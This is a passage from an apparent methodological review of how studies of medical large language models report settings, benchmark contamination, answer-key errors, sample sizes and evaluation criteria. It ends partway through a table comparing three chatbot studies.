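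Web search and retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, raise the same issue. A model that finds the current guideline online may answer correctly even if its training data contained nothing on the subject. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) found that only ten of 159 studies from leading medical journals mentioned whether the model had access to web-based information.

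Earlier messages in a chat can also affect an answer. When a researcher types many questions into one chat, an early mistake can carry over into later answers, and asking the questions in a different order could produce a different score. Queries sent through an API are independent unless the researcher includes earlier messages.

Some apps also remember information between chats, so a doctor's account might produce more technical answers than a patient's. Under REFINE, authors report whether the model kept any context within a conversation or across conversations. The team with the 25 heart attack questions started a new chat for each one, first clearing the conversation history, cookies and cache. This is good practice, but a provider may store some memories with the user's account, and clearing the browser wouldn't remove those. Reporting whether the account was new or had its memory switched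 off would help.

### Sampling settings

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting, *T*, changes the probabilities before the software picks a token, by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

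Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The most likely diagnosis is" and, at a temperature of 1, gives pneumonia a 60% chance, COVID-19 30% and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chances become 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 47%, 33% and 19%. The model is the same in each case, but at the highest setting it names a collapsed lung nearly nine times as often as at the lowest. If a paper doesn't report the temperature, readers can't tell how much to expect the answers to vary or whether a hospital using another setting should expect the same performance.

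Many newer models can reason before answering, and users can often choose how much, so temperature is no longer the only setting that matters. The team that tested models on the Japanese radiology exam noticed that GPT-5.1, unlike OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, did no reasoning by default, so they set its reasoning effort to "medium". If they had kept the default and written "default settings", the statement would have been true, but many readers would have assumed that the model had reasoned.

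Settings also differ between providers. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (2026) ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and low verbosity, and ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at a temperature of 0.5. Readers should know that GPT-5 used minimal reasoning before they compare it with the other two. MI-CLEAR-LLM's item covers settings that modify randomness, which don't clearly include reasoning effort. REFINE's wording, "all model generation settings", is better because it will still apply when providers introduce new settings.

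### Combining repeated runs

Because answers vary, some researchers ask each question several times. Their rule for combining the answers can matter more than the choice of model.

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.7, and the runs are independent. The table shows its expected score under four rules.

| Rule | Formula for *n* runs | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
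| Average over all runs | 0.7 | 70% | 70% |
| Correct in a majority of runs | Chance of more than *n*/2 successes | 78% | 84% |
| Correct at least once | 1 − 0.3<sup>*n*</sup> | 97% | 99.8% |
| Correct every time | 0.7<sup>*n*</sup> | 34% | 17% |

For the majority vote with five runs, the model needs three, four or five correct answers. The chances of these are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, which add up to 84%. (Real runs on the same question are not fully independent, which usually narrows the gaps between the rules.)

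All four figures accurately describe the same model. The average is the most useful for someone who will ask once and act on the answer. "Correct at least once" shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all, which may be enough if a specialist will look through several suggestions. "Correct every time" measures consistency. Readers can be misled if they compare scores without knowing how each was calculated. A much weaker model, with a 40% chance of success on each run, would score 92% if one success in five were enough, and would appear to beat the 70% model scored by majority vote.

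Running the same model five times instead of three also changes its score, halving it under the strictest rule and raising it under the two less strict ones.

Researchers use different rules for scoring repeated runs. Park and colleagues quote one team that took the majority vote of three runs, another that averaged five risk scores for each person, and a third that ran each question three times but used only the first session for its main result. A fourth team had models suggest three diagnoses, repeated this five times, and counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared among the suggestions. This gave each model up to 15 chances per case at a given temperature. Sometimes a person chooses which answer to score, so REFINE includes an item on how authors selected the final output. If a radiologist picks the best of five responses, the score partly measures the radiologist's judgment.

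### What published studies report

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 137 studies that informed the first draft of CHART. The reviewers searched three databases in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and all but two of the studies tested ChatGPT. Only one of the 137 fully described the version of the model it tested. The table compares these figures with those of Ko and colleagues, who reviewed studies up to June 2024 from journals in the top tenth of their specialties.

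| Information reported | Huo and colleagues (137 studies) | Ko and colleagues (159 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Date of queries | 39.4% | 50.9% |
| Full or exact prompts | 67.9% | 49.1% |
| Number of queries or attempts | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| How queries were divided between chats | 23.4% | 34.0% |

The large gap in the first row probably comes mostly from different definitions. Ko and colleagues counted studies that mentioned a version, and seem to have accepted labels such as "GPT-4". Huo and colleagues required a full description. In a footnote, they report that 59 of the ChatGPT studies (44%) said whether they had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Better journals and later dates could explain some of the remaining difference. Definitions also differ slightly in the other rows, so those rows can't show whether reporting improved between the two reviews.

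Only two of the 137 studies reported the temperature, but most researchers were probably using an app that didn't show it. That excuse doesn't apply to the date, the number of queries or the prompts, which any researcher can write down. Every team must also have had the chatbot's full responses in order to mark them, but only 65 studies (47.4%) provided them. Suh and colleagues also judged the reporting in radiology papers insufficient.

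More recent figures come from *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), which used a program to search the titles and abstracts of 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. Of the records that named a model, 67.8% specified it adequately by the paper's definition. This share rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. It was highest in studies that compared models, at 83.4%. Among types of empirical study, it was lowest in randomised trials, at 50.0%.

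A record passed if it gave a version, an access date, a setting such as temperature, or something equivalent. This is lenient, because a temperature without a version doesn't identify the model. But the program didn't read the methods section, so it failed some studies that may have given the version there. This could affect trials more than other studies, since a trial's abstract also has to cover the patients, the randomisation and the outcomes. The data show that readers of the abstract couldn't identify the version in 29 of 58 trials, which is a problem because many people read only the abstract. They don't support the broader conclusion of Bin Tareaf and colleagues that half of the randomised evidence can't be attributed to a particular version.

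### How old the tested models are

Readers can also use the version to judge whether a result applies to the models people use now. For each paper, Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted the quarters from the release of the newest model it named until the paper came out, which they call the evaluation lag. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

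Some increase in lag was inevitable, because a model that is no longer updated gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. They avoided a little over half of that growth by moving to newer models.

The exact figures depend on guesses about which model version each study used. The team could calculate a lag for only 5,775 records, about half of the total, because the titles and abstracts of the rest didn't name a model with a known release date. Since abstracts often name only a family, such as GPT-4, the team assumed that each study used the latest release available when it was published. This makes studies look more up to date than they were. When the team assumed the earliest release instead, the lag grew about twice as fast.

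The name "ChatGPT" probably causes an error in the opposite direction. Bin Tareaf and colleagues group "GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT" as one discontinued family, which accounts for 2,070 records with a median lag of eight quarters. A 2026 abstract that mentions only ChatGPT therefore seems to count as a study of GPT-3.5, even if the researchers used the newest model in the app. The lag also grew, though more slowly, among the 3,468 records that named a family with releases in 2024 or later, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

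The same guesses weaken the most striking claim about trials. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials, because 62% of trials named a discontinued family and the rest were about as current as other studies. But a trial that started in early 2023 had few other models to choose from, so its slowness could be why it ended up with a discontinued one. And if a slow trial used an old version of a family still receiving updates, the method would date it by a newer release and make it look current. The team acknowledges that only 22 trials named an active family and that some effect of timelines may remain. These guesses would be unnecessary if abstracts routinely gave the exact version and the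 dates of the queries.

### What authors can't report about closed models

Authors can't report everything about a closed model, one that its provider runs without releasing the weights. The provider may not disclose the training data, the system prompt in its app or even a precise version number. This affects most of the literature, since 136 of the 137 studies in the review by Huo and colleagues tested closed models. Detailed checklist items on model identity aren't necessarily pointless for these studies, even if authors have to leave some of them blank.

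A blank is less useful than an explicit statement that something is unknown, though. With a blank, readers can't tell whether the provider withheld the information or the authors forgot to include it. Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors already have to make such a statement. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) sets out what they can still provide:

- the model's name and the provider's own version label
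- the exact range of dates on which they used it
- any changes to the model or system prompt that the provider announced during the study
- saved prompts and outputs, where possible
- a statement, as a limitation, if the provider doesn't guarantee that the version will stay the same.

These details also affect how much researchers can claim. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026) limits its findings to the outputs of public chatbots during a defined period and warns against reading them as permanent rankings of the hidden models. Researchers can support this modest claim without knowing anything about the models' weights.

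Saved outputs are the most valuable item on the list because they remain useful after the provider withdraws the model. Other researchers can still check the original marking, look for errors that the first team missed or score the answers on a different scale. They can't ask the model new questions, and if the first team ran each question only once, they can't find out how much its answers would have varied. Privacy can also prevent a team from publishing prompts that contain patients' records. Invented records avoid this problem, and radiologists wrote 160 fictitious liver scan reports for one study quoted by Park and colleagues. However, invented records may be tidier than real ones.

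Researchers could avoid most of these problems by testing only open models, which they can store and run again years later. This is often the better choice for a study of a new method. But it would leave out the closed chatbots that many patients and doctors use, which need testing even if nobody can repeat the test exactly. One compromise is to also run an open model on the same questions, so that later researchers have at least one result they can reproduce in full.

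## Test questions, reference answers and sample size

Readers can't interpret a model's score without knowing which questions the team asked it. A score of 80% could come from 50 exam questions that have been online for a decade or from 1,000 new ones based on hospital records.

### Where the questions came from

Authors should state who wrote or selected the questions, when, and from what source, even if the benchmark is well known. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) reports that MedQA's developers collected its questions from public websites in 2020, and traces a sample of them to three online question banks for students. A paper that describes MedQA as "the US licensing exam" therefore gives the wrong source.

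Readers also need to know which patients, languages and settings the questions represent. *PersianMedQA* (2025), for example, uses official Iranian residency exams from 2011 to 2024. TRIPOD-LLM covers most of this, since it has authors report the sources, languages and countries of origin of their data and explain why they omitted any. CHART requires only the sources of the prompts. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed 56 medical benchmarks and judged 37 insufficiently diverse or representative.

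If the questions are based on real patients, the way researchers chose the patients affects the score. McKinney and colleagues suggest using consecutive cases, because hand-picked ones tend to resemble textbook examples. They also warn against including information that a doctor wouldn't have had at the time. For example, detecting sepsis is easy if the notes already mention the antibiotics given to treat it.

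Exclusions can make a test easier too. In *CardioBench* (2026), 16 cardiology physicians wrote the questions, and senior reviewers revised or removed any with too little context, inconsistent answer keys or several equally defensible answers. Removing questions with several defensible answers makes scoring much simpler, but doctors often face such decisions, and the resulting score only applies to cases with one clear answer. Authors should therefore report how many questions they excluded for each reason.

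### How contamination happens and how to check for it

Medical exam questions often appear on the web with their answers, and developers collect much of their training text there. A model that has seen a question may remember the answer without being able to work it out. Fine-tuning on medical questions can have a similar effect. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on medical question sets could regenerate 14% to 21% of answer options that the researchers had removed.

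Benchmark creators can reduce the risk of contamination by keeping some questions private or by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the questions and leave them out of training. Chen and colleagues found that 49 of the 56 benchmarks did not address contamination.

When researchers know the training data, they can search it directly for test questions. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) searched for eight-word sequences shared by its fine-tuning data and four test sets, and found overlaps of 0.08% to 0.24%. A search for similar meanings found 12 close pairs. Eight only shared stock phrases such as "A 45-year-old male presents with", and the other four were removed from training. These searches are a good check of the fine-tuning data, but they don't cover what the underlying model had already learned.

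The team also had physicians write 100 new questions. The model got 73% of them right, compared with an average of 75% on the benchmarks, and the team concluded that memorisation had not inflated its scores. That conclusion is too strong, because with 100 questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 81%, so the benchmark scores could still be inflated by several points. The new questions may also have been easier.

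Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers usually have to rely on indirect checks:

- **Completion.** The *MedFact* (2025) team gave models the first half of each text and asked them to continue it. A close match suggests that the model has seen the text before.
- **Web search.** The *PersianMedQA* team searched the web for exact copies of fewer than 50 of its questions and found very few.
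- **Dates.** The same team found that accuracy stayed about the same on exams from 2023 and 2024, which were too recent for most of the models' training data. But exams also vary in difficulty. The team attributed a dip in 2020 and 2021 to harder questions, and an easier exam could hide a drop in the same way.

Different checks for contamination can disagree. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) estimated how familiar models were with exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. The estimates suggested limited contamination, but they didn't match how far scores fell when the researchers altered the questions. This may be because the method measured exposure only to the questions, and the answers are harder to find online.

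Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *From Small to Large*. They showed 12 models only the answer options for 2,576 questions from three benchmarks and asked them to write the missing question. An LLM judge decided whether the result matched the original. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. When the researchers hid the answer options, this gap grew from 7.4 to 14.5 percentage points.

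Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity raises the score slightly but doesn't account for most of it. This is probably right, though the experiment can't prove it. A model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive options, and an easy question may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with memory. But a model might also recognise a question and recall the answer without being able to write the question itself, so the 81.0% can't be treated as a contamination-free score.

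### What authors can say about secret training data

Authors who test a closed model can't promise that it never saw their questions, but they can still report:

- when the questions and answers became public, and the model's stated training cutoff
- whether the model could search the web during the test, since it might have found the answer key
- which contamination checks they ran, on how many questions, and the results
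- the score on questions published after the cutoff, with the number of questions
- a statement that contamination remains possible, if they can't rule it out.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) states that contamination can't be fully ruled out for older clinical knowledge, especially a guideline from 2021.

These details matter most when a result is disputed. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes the reaction to a study in which general-purpose models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialist tools, objected that the general models had already been exposed to the questions and answers. Readers can judge such an objection better if the paper gives the relevant dates and any checks for prior exposure.

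### What counts as a correct answer

The reference standard is usually an exam key, a clinical guideline or the judgement of an expert panel. Readers need the source and version of an exam key, and the issuing organisation, edition and date of a guideline. They need to know how many experts were on a panel, what their qualifications were, whether they answered independently, and how they settled disagreements.

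Even exam answer keys can be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on all 1,273 MedQA test questions, and 63 of its answers did not match the key. They looked up each of these 63 questions in its original question bank. Fourteen depended on a figure that was missing from MedQA, such as a chest scan. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. The remaining 37 were clearly the model's errors.

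In one of the ambiguous questions, a three-month-old baby has a heart murmur and difficulty breathing while feeding. The question bank has since corrected the question by adding that she has muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to a deletion in chromosome 22. The MedQA benchmark still has the old version, without the clue that distinguishes the deletion from the effects of the mother drinking alcohol during pregnancy.

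Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 got wrong, and found 26 that were flawed. Dropping these would raise o1's score from 95% to 97%, but the correction would be biased, because removing flawed questions only when the model misses them can only raise its score. The other 1,210 questions probably include flawed ones too, and o1 may have matched the key on some of those by luck or memory. Evaluators could correct the score fairly by checking every question, or at least a random sample, without looking at the model's answers.

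The errors can be much larger when an LLM helped write the reference answers. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to do the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. The copies agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 questions. For 286 questions, or 27% of the whole test, the original answer was probably wrong or the question had no calculable answer.

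Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the new answer 37 times and with the original 10 times. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher on the 887 questions when Ye and colleagues marked them against the new answers. Some of that increase could be misleading, because most of the new answers also came from an LLM, so a tested model that made the same mistake as that LLM would get credit for it. Still, the physicians' results suggest that the original answers were the bigger problem.

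Errors in the answer key don't always change which model comes first. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a newer LLM to audit the questions that every model missed and those on which the four leading models disagreed. The LLM flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 125 of these 552 questions. Removing those 125 left the order of the 12 models unchanged. Such errors matter more for claims that a model exceeds a fixed threshold, such as human expert performance.

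### Disagreement, new guidance and corrections

Authors can estimate how reliable an answer key is by having outside experts check a random sample. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three resident physicians who had not helped build the benchmark checked 100 of its 1,500 items. They found 96 answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. Reporting these counts takes little space and is more useful than stating that "experts validated the answers".

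When experts disagree about a reference answer, authors should report how often and why. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), physicians reviewing the reference answers disagreed about completeness for 116 entries and about relevance for 32. The researchers looked at 50 of the disputed entries and found that most of the disagreement was about how much detail to include, which is much less worrying than disagreement about the right drug. Teams need to save the original votes to report this. The *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) team kept its final reference labels but not a complete record of the disagreements behind them.

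Some questions will remain disputed. Authors can accept several answers, or they can keep one answer and report the score with and without the disputed questions. Either is better than deleting those questions without reporting it.

Reference answers can become wrong when guidelines change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) distinguishes 12 types of revision, including replaced recommendations, new thresholds and withdrawn advice. If a guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should start treatment from 140 to 130, the correct answer for a patient at 135 changes from "don't treat" to "treat". Authors should mark answers against the guidance in force when they queried the model and identify the questions affected by a recent change. A model trained before the change may have had no chance to learn the new advice,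 but following its answer could still harm a patient.

Annotators can help catch these changes. For *SentryLine* (2026), two annotators wrote answers based on the current American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline. They recorded any doubts about whether the guideline was up to date in a separate field instead of resolving them alone.

A corrected answer key needs a version number, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. *ClinicalBench* (2026) sets a good example by releasing both the original LLM-written answers and a version with 54 corrections, and by stating which version was used for its results.

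### How much a small test can show

Suppose a model gets 40 out of 50 questions right. Its score is 80%, but a different set of 50 similar questions would probably have given a different score. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this causes. For a proportion *p* from *n* questions, the 95% Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

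If a model answers 40 of 50 test questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 67% to 89%, so the model could be barely adequate or close to excellent. With 400 correct out of 500, the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%.

Many researchers use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works well for large tests. It fails when a model gets all 50 questions right, because the interval then has no width, which implies that the model never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval for the same result is 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that, with 100 questions, the simple "95%" interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and much of the literature on expert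 rating uses tests this small.

Running each question several times doesn't make up for having too few questions. Fifty questions run five times each produce 250 answers, but these aren't independent, because a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per question and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same question. If *ρ* is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the effective sample size is 250 / 4.2, or about 60.

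If the model gets 200 of the 250 answers right, treating them all as independent gives an interval of 75% to 84%. Using the effective sample size gives a more realistic 68% to 88%. More runs would hardly narrow this interval, because with this correlation even a million runs per question would only bring the effective sample size to 62.5. Repeated runs still show how consistent a model is, but a more precise score requires more questions.

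The same problem arises when several questions concern one patient, or when researchers translate one question into several languages. *SentryLine*, for example, has 315 rows from 105 conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) on one reading test with many questions about each passage. He recommends reporting the number of clusters as well as the number of questions. Failing to allow for clusters seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

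CHART requires authors to explain how they chose their sample size. Ideally, they calculate it beforehand from the smallest difference that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between models that score 80% and 85%, a team would need about 900 questions per model if each model answered different questions. If both models answered the same questions, and exactly one model was right on 15% of the questions, about 470 questions would be enough.

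### Comparing models and groups of patients

When two models answer the same questions, neither can benefit from an easier test. Researchers need to compare the models question by question to take advantage of this. McNemar's test does so using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose Model A gets 160 of 200 questions right and Model B gets 174. The table shows two ways this could happen.

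| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | *P* value (exact McNemar's test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 157 | 3 | 17 | 23 | 0.003 |
| Second case | 137 | 23 | 37 | 3 | 0.09 |

The scores are 80% and 87% in both cases, but only the first case is strong evidence that B is better. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, so authors should report all four counts or publish the result for every question. None of the five checklists compared earlier explicitly requires this, though it would be easy to add.

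Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a paired test when models answer the same questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat their top four models as tied because the models' intervals overlap on every benchmark. This is suitably cautious, but a paired test might still separate them.

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so even if all 12 were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about three "significant" differences on average. Holm's method corrects for this by setting a stricter threshold for the smallest *P* value and relaxing it step by step for the others. Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of a small model to improve its reasoning.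 The gain on one benchmark would have been just significant as a single test (*P* = 0.048), but it was not significant after correction (*P* = 0.15). Authors should therefore report how many comparisons they made, including those they left out of the paper.

Results for subgroups have both problems, since there are many possible groups and most are small. If 20 of 200 questions concern children and the model gets 16 of them right, the interval for children is 58% to 92%. An interval this wide can't show that the model is safe for children, or that it is worse for them than for adults. McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups in advance, typically by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. Authors should still report small subgroups, with the counts, because other researchers may be able to combine them with later results.

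### Following questions through the study

An LLM evaluation could use a flow diagram like PRISMA's to show how candidate questions became scored responses. Here is an invented example for one model.

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Collect candidates: 400 from an exam bank, 220 written by clinicians | | 620 questions |
| Remove duplicates | 40 | 580 questions |
| Check the questions and answers | 130: 45 lacked a necessary image, 50 had an outdated answer, 35 had no answer that experts could agree on | 450 questions |
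| Set some aside for developing the prompt | 50 | 400 questions |
| Ask each question three times | | 1,200 queries |
| Collect the responses | 12 technical failures | 1,188 responses |
| Separate refusals | 30 | 1,158 responses |
| Separate invalid outputs, such as answers cut off halfway | 18 | 1,140 scored responses |

If 969 of the scored responses are correct, the model's accuracy is 85% on scored responses but 81% on all queries. A second model that answered every query and got 984 right would score 82% on both measures, so which model ranks higher depends on the measure. Authors need to say which they used and, ideally, give both.

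Refusals need their own row because they aren't always failures. Ye and colleagues argue that a model should get credit for declining to calculate a score when the notes lack the necessary information. That argument doesn't apply to a refusal to answer a clear question about a drug dose, or to an answer that the software cut off.

CHART's diagram covers less of this process. It has spaces for the total number of prompts and their sources, but none for the candidate questions or the reasons for excluding any. Its single space for "missing/invalid" responses would combine the example's 60 failures, refusals and cut-off answers into one number. But it records the chat sessions, the evaluators and any discrepancies between repeat queries, which the table above leaves out. The simplest solution would be to add the selection of questions to the start of CHART's diagram and split its "missing/invalid"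 space into three.

TRIPOD-LLM's item on the flow of data through a study applies only to research that uses patient data or health records. It does not require a team that discards a third of its exam questions to report the exclusions.

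## Choosing what to measure

Once a team has its questions and reference answers, it has to decide which qualities of the model's answers to judge. A free-text answer can be correct but unreadable, or kind in tone but dangerous to follow. The existing checklists let each team choose which of these qualities to judge.

### From Med-PaLM to QUEST

Google's Med-PaLM study was an early attempt to evaluate answers on a broad set of criteria. Besides scientific consensus and possible harm, clinicians judged whether an answer contained errors, left something out, showed bias, and reflected correct understanding of the question and correct reasoning. They rated the likelihood of harm separately from its severity, which is useful because a rare fatal mistake and a common trivial one need different responses. Five people in India with no medical background also rated how helpful and actionable the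 answers were.

Later teams mostly chose their own axes. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people rated LLM outputs, and sorted what they found into 17 dimensions. They grouped these under five principles, whose initials give the framework its name, QUEST:

- **Quality of information:** accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement and usefulness
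- **Understanding and reasoning:** understanding of the question, and logical reasoning
- **Expression style and persona:** clarity and empathy
- **Safety and harm:** bias, harm, awareness of the model's own limits, and fabrication, falsification or plagiarism
- **Trust and confidence:** trust and satisfaction

QUEST is useful for choosing which dimensions to evaluate, since it gives a definition and a sample question for each. It is less useful for scoring responses. Tam and colleagues adapted most of the definitions from a general dictionary, and some overlap. "Agreement" means that a response fits established facts and also that it doesn't contradict itself, while "accuracy" already covers factual correctness. A rater who finds a false statement could reasonably lower the response's score on either dimension or both.

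Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025 and reduced their evaluation axes to six indicators. The table shows how many studies used each indicator and what they meant by it. Some studies gave an indicator more than one meaning.

| Indicator | Studies using it (of 71) | What they meant by it |
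|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56 | Factually correct (45), consistent with guidelines or other established sources (12), backed by credible evidence (10), up to date (4) |
| Relevance | 38 | Gives advice people can act on (20), answers the question asked (17), fits the user's situation (8) |
| Completeness | 37 | Covers the essential points (23), gives sufficient information (13), goes into detail (6) |
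| Clarity | 27 | Easy to understand (27), well organised (5) |
| Safety | 18 | Could cause harm (12), could confuse or alarm (6), includes suitable warnings (1) |
| Consistency | 13 | Gives a stable answer when asked again (8), doesn't contradict itself (6) |

Five of the 71 studies did not define their axes. Twelve assessed whether an answer could cause harm, which is surprisingly few for studies of medical advice.

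### One word, several meanings

Different definitions of accuracy can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a chatbot recommends antibiotics for every sore throat and correctly explains how they kill bacteria. A rater checking each factual statement might find no errors, but a rater comparing the advice with a guideline would reject it, because viruses cause most sore throats. If the chatbot tells parents to keep peanuts away from children until the age of three, its answer would match an old reference standard but fail a current one. American paediatricians gave that advice in 2000 for children at high risk of allergy and have since reversed it.

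If two papers report an accuracy of 85%, readers need to know which kind of accuracy each team measured. A reporting guideline can make this clear by requiring authors to report their definition of accuracy and the exact question they gave to raters.

Combining studies that have already been published is harder. Yang and colleagues filed axes labelled "usefulness" under relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined the word. Other reviewers have sorted the same words differently. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from Japanese government guidelines on AI for businesses. The table compares where the three reviews put some common qualities.

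| Quality of an answer | Tam and colleagues (QUEST) | Yang and colleagues | Matsuoka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Usefulness | Relevance, completeness or clarity | Prevention of misinformation |
| Actionable | Usefulness | Relevance | Verifiability |
| Clear | Clarity | Clarity | Explainability |
| Comprehensive | Comprehensiveness | Completeness | Fairness and inclusiveness |
| Consistent with guidelines | Agreement | Accuracy | Not listed |
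| Up to date | Currency | Accuracy | Not listed |

Some of these choices are defensible, but classifying "comprehensive" under fairness is hard to justify, and it affects the results. Matsuoka and colleagues report that fairness and inclusiveness had the lowest average score of any domain (0.58 out of 1) and conclude that models struggle to produce equitable outputs. Their category also includes the terms "concise" and "acceptability", so some of the low scores could come from long-winded or incomplete answers that treat every group of patients equally.

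Matsuoka and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to help with the sorting and then ran an automated check, which found that 98.9% of the values were in the domain implied by their metric type. This shows that the sorting was consistent but not that it was correct, because a rule that always put "concise" under fairness would also pass.

### What researchers measure most often

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these reviews, covering 519 studies published between 2022 and 2024. Of these studies, 95.4% assessed accuracy. Far fewer assessed fairness, bias and toxicity (15.8%), practical matters of deployment (4.6%), or calibration and uncertainty (1.2%). If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to check an answer.

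*Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*, OpenEvidence's summary of the review, reports that only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a more recent review of 187 studies, found a similar pattern. Of these studies, 94.1% assessed accuracy, 2.7% assessed calibration and uncertainty, and only 8% assessed four or more dimensions. Real patient data were more common, at 24.1%, though this may partly reflect the specialty. Another 25.7% of the studies reported their data sources too poorly for the reviewers to identify them.

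Matsuoka and colleagues found that only 143 of the 247 studies they reviewed (57.9%) measured accuracy. The reviews give no single figure for how many studies measure accuracy because they used different inclusion criteria and definitions. How often studies of medical LLMs check whether answers are correct probably varies less than the reviews' figures do. Privacy and security are clearer gaps, since only two of the 247 studies evaluated privacy and none evaluated security.

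The 247 studies also reported their results in forms that are hard to combine, including percentages, ratings on scales, readability grades and measures of agreement. Matsuoka and colleagues sensibly summarised each type separately, but they also converted everything to a scale from 0 to 1 for a rough comparison. On that scale, the median accuracy was 0.85 for studies using ratings and 0.72 for studies using percentages.

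This doesn't mean that models did better in the studies with ratings. An average rating of 4 out of 5 becomes 0.8 if a reviewer divides by five, or 0.75 if the reviewer counts the lowest mark, 1, as zero. Neither figure is the share of answers that were correct. Every answer might have had a small flaw, or most might have been perfect and a few dangerously wrong.

Mean accuracy also depends on which models are counted. When a study tested several models, Matsuoka and colleagues averaged the models' scores, which gave a mean accuracy of 0.73 across studies. Using only the best model from each study raised the mean to 0.78.

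### Three studies that followed CHART

If complete reporting led teams to measure the same things, studies that follow the same checklist should start to use similar measures. Three studies from 2026 allow a small test of this. All three used CHART, the guideline for studies of chatbot health advice, and each compared five public chatbots on a single set of questions. They are *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*; *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, on vegetarian and vegan diets; and *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, on vitamin D deficiency in children.

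| | Lung cancer | Vegetarian and vegan diets | Vitamin D |
|---|---|---|---|
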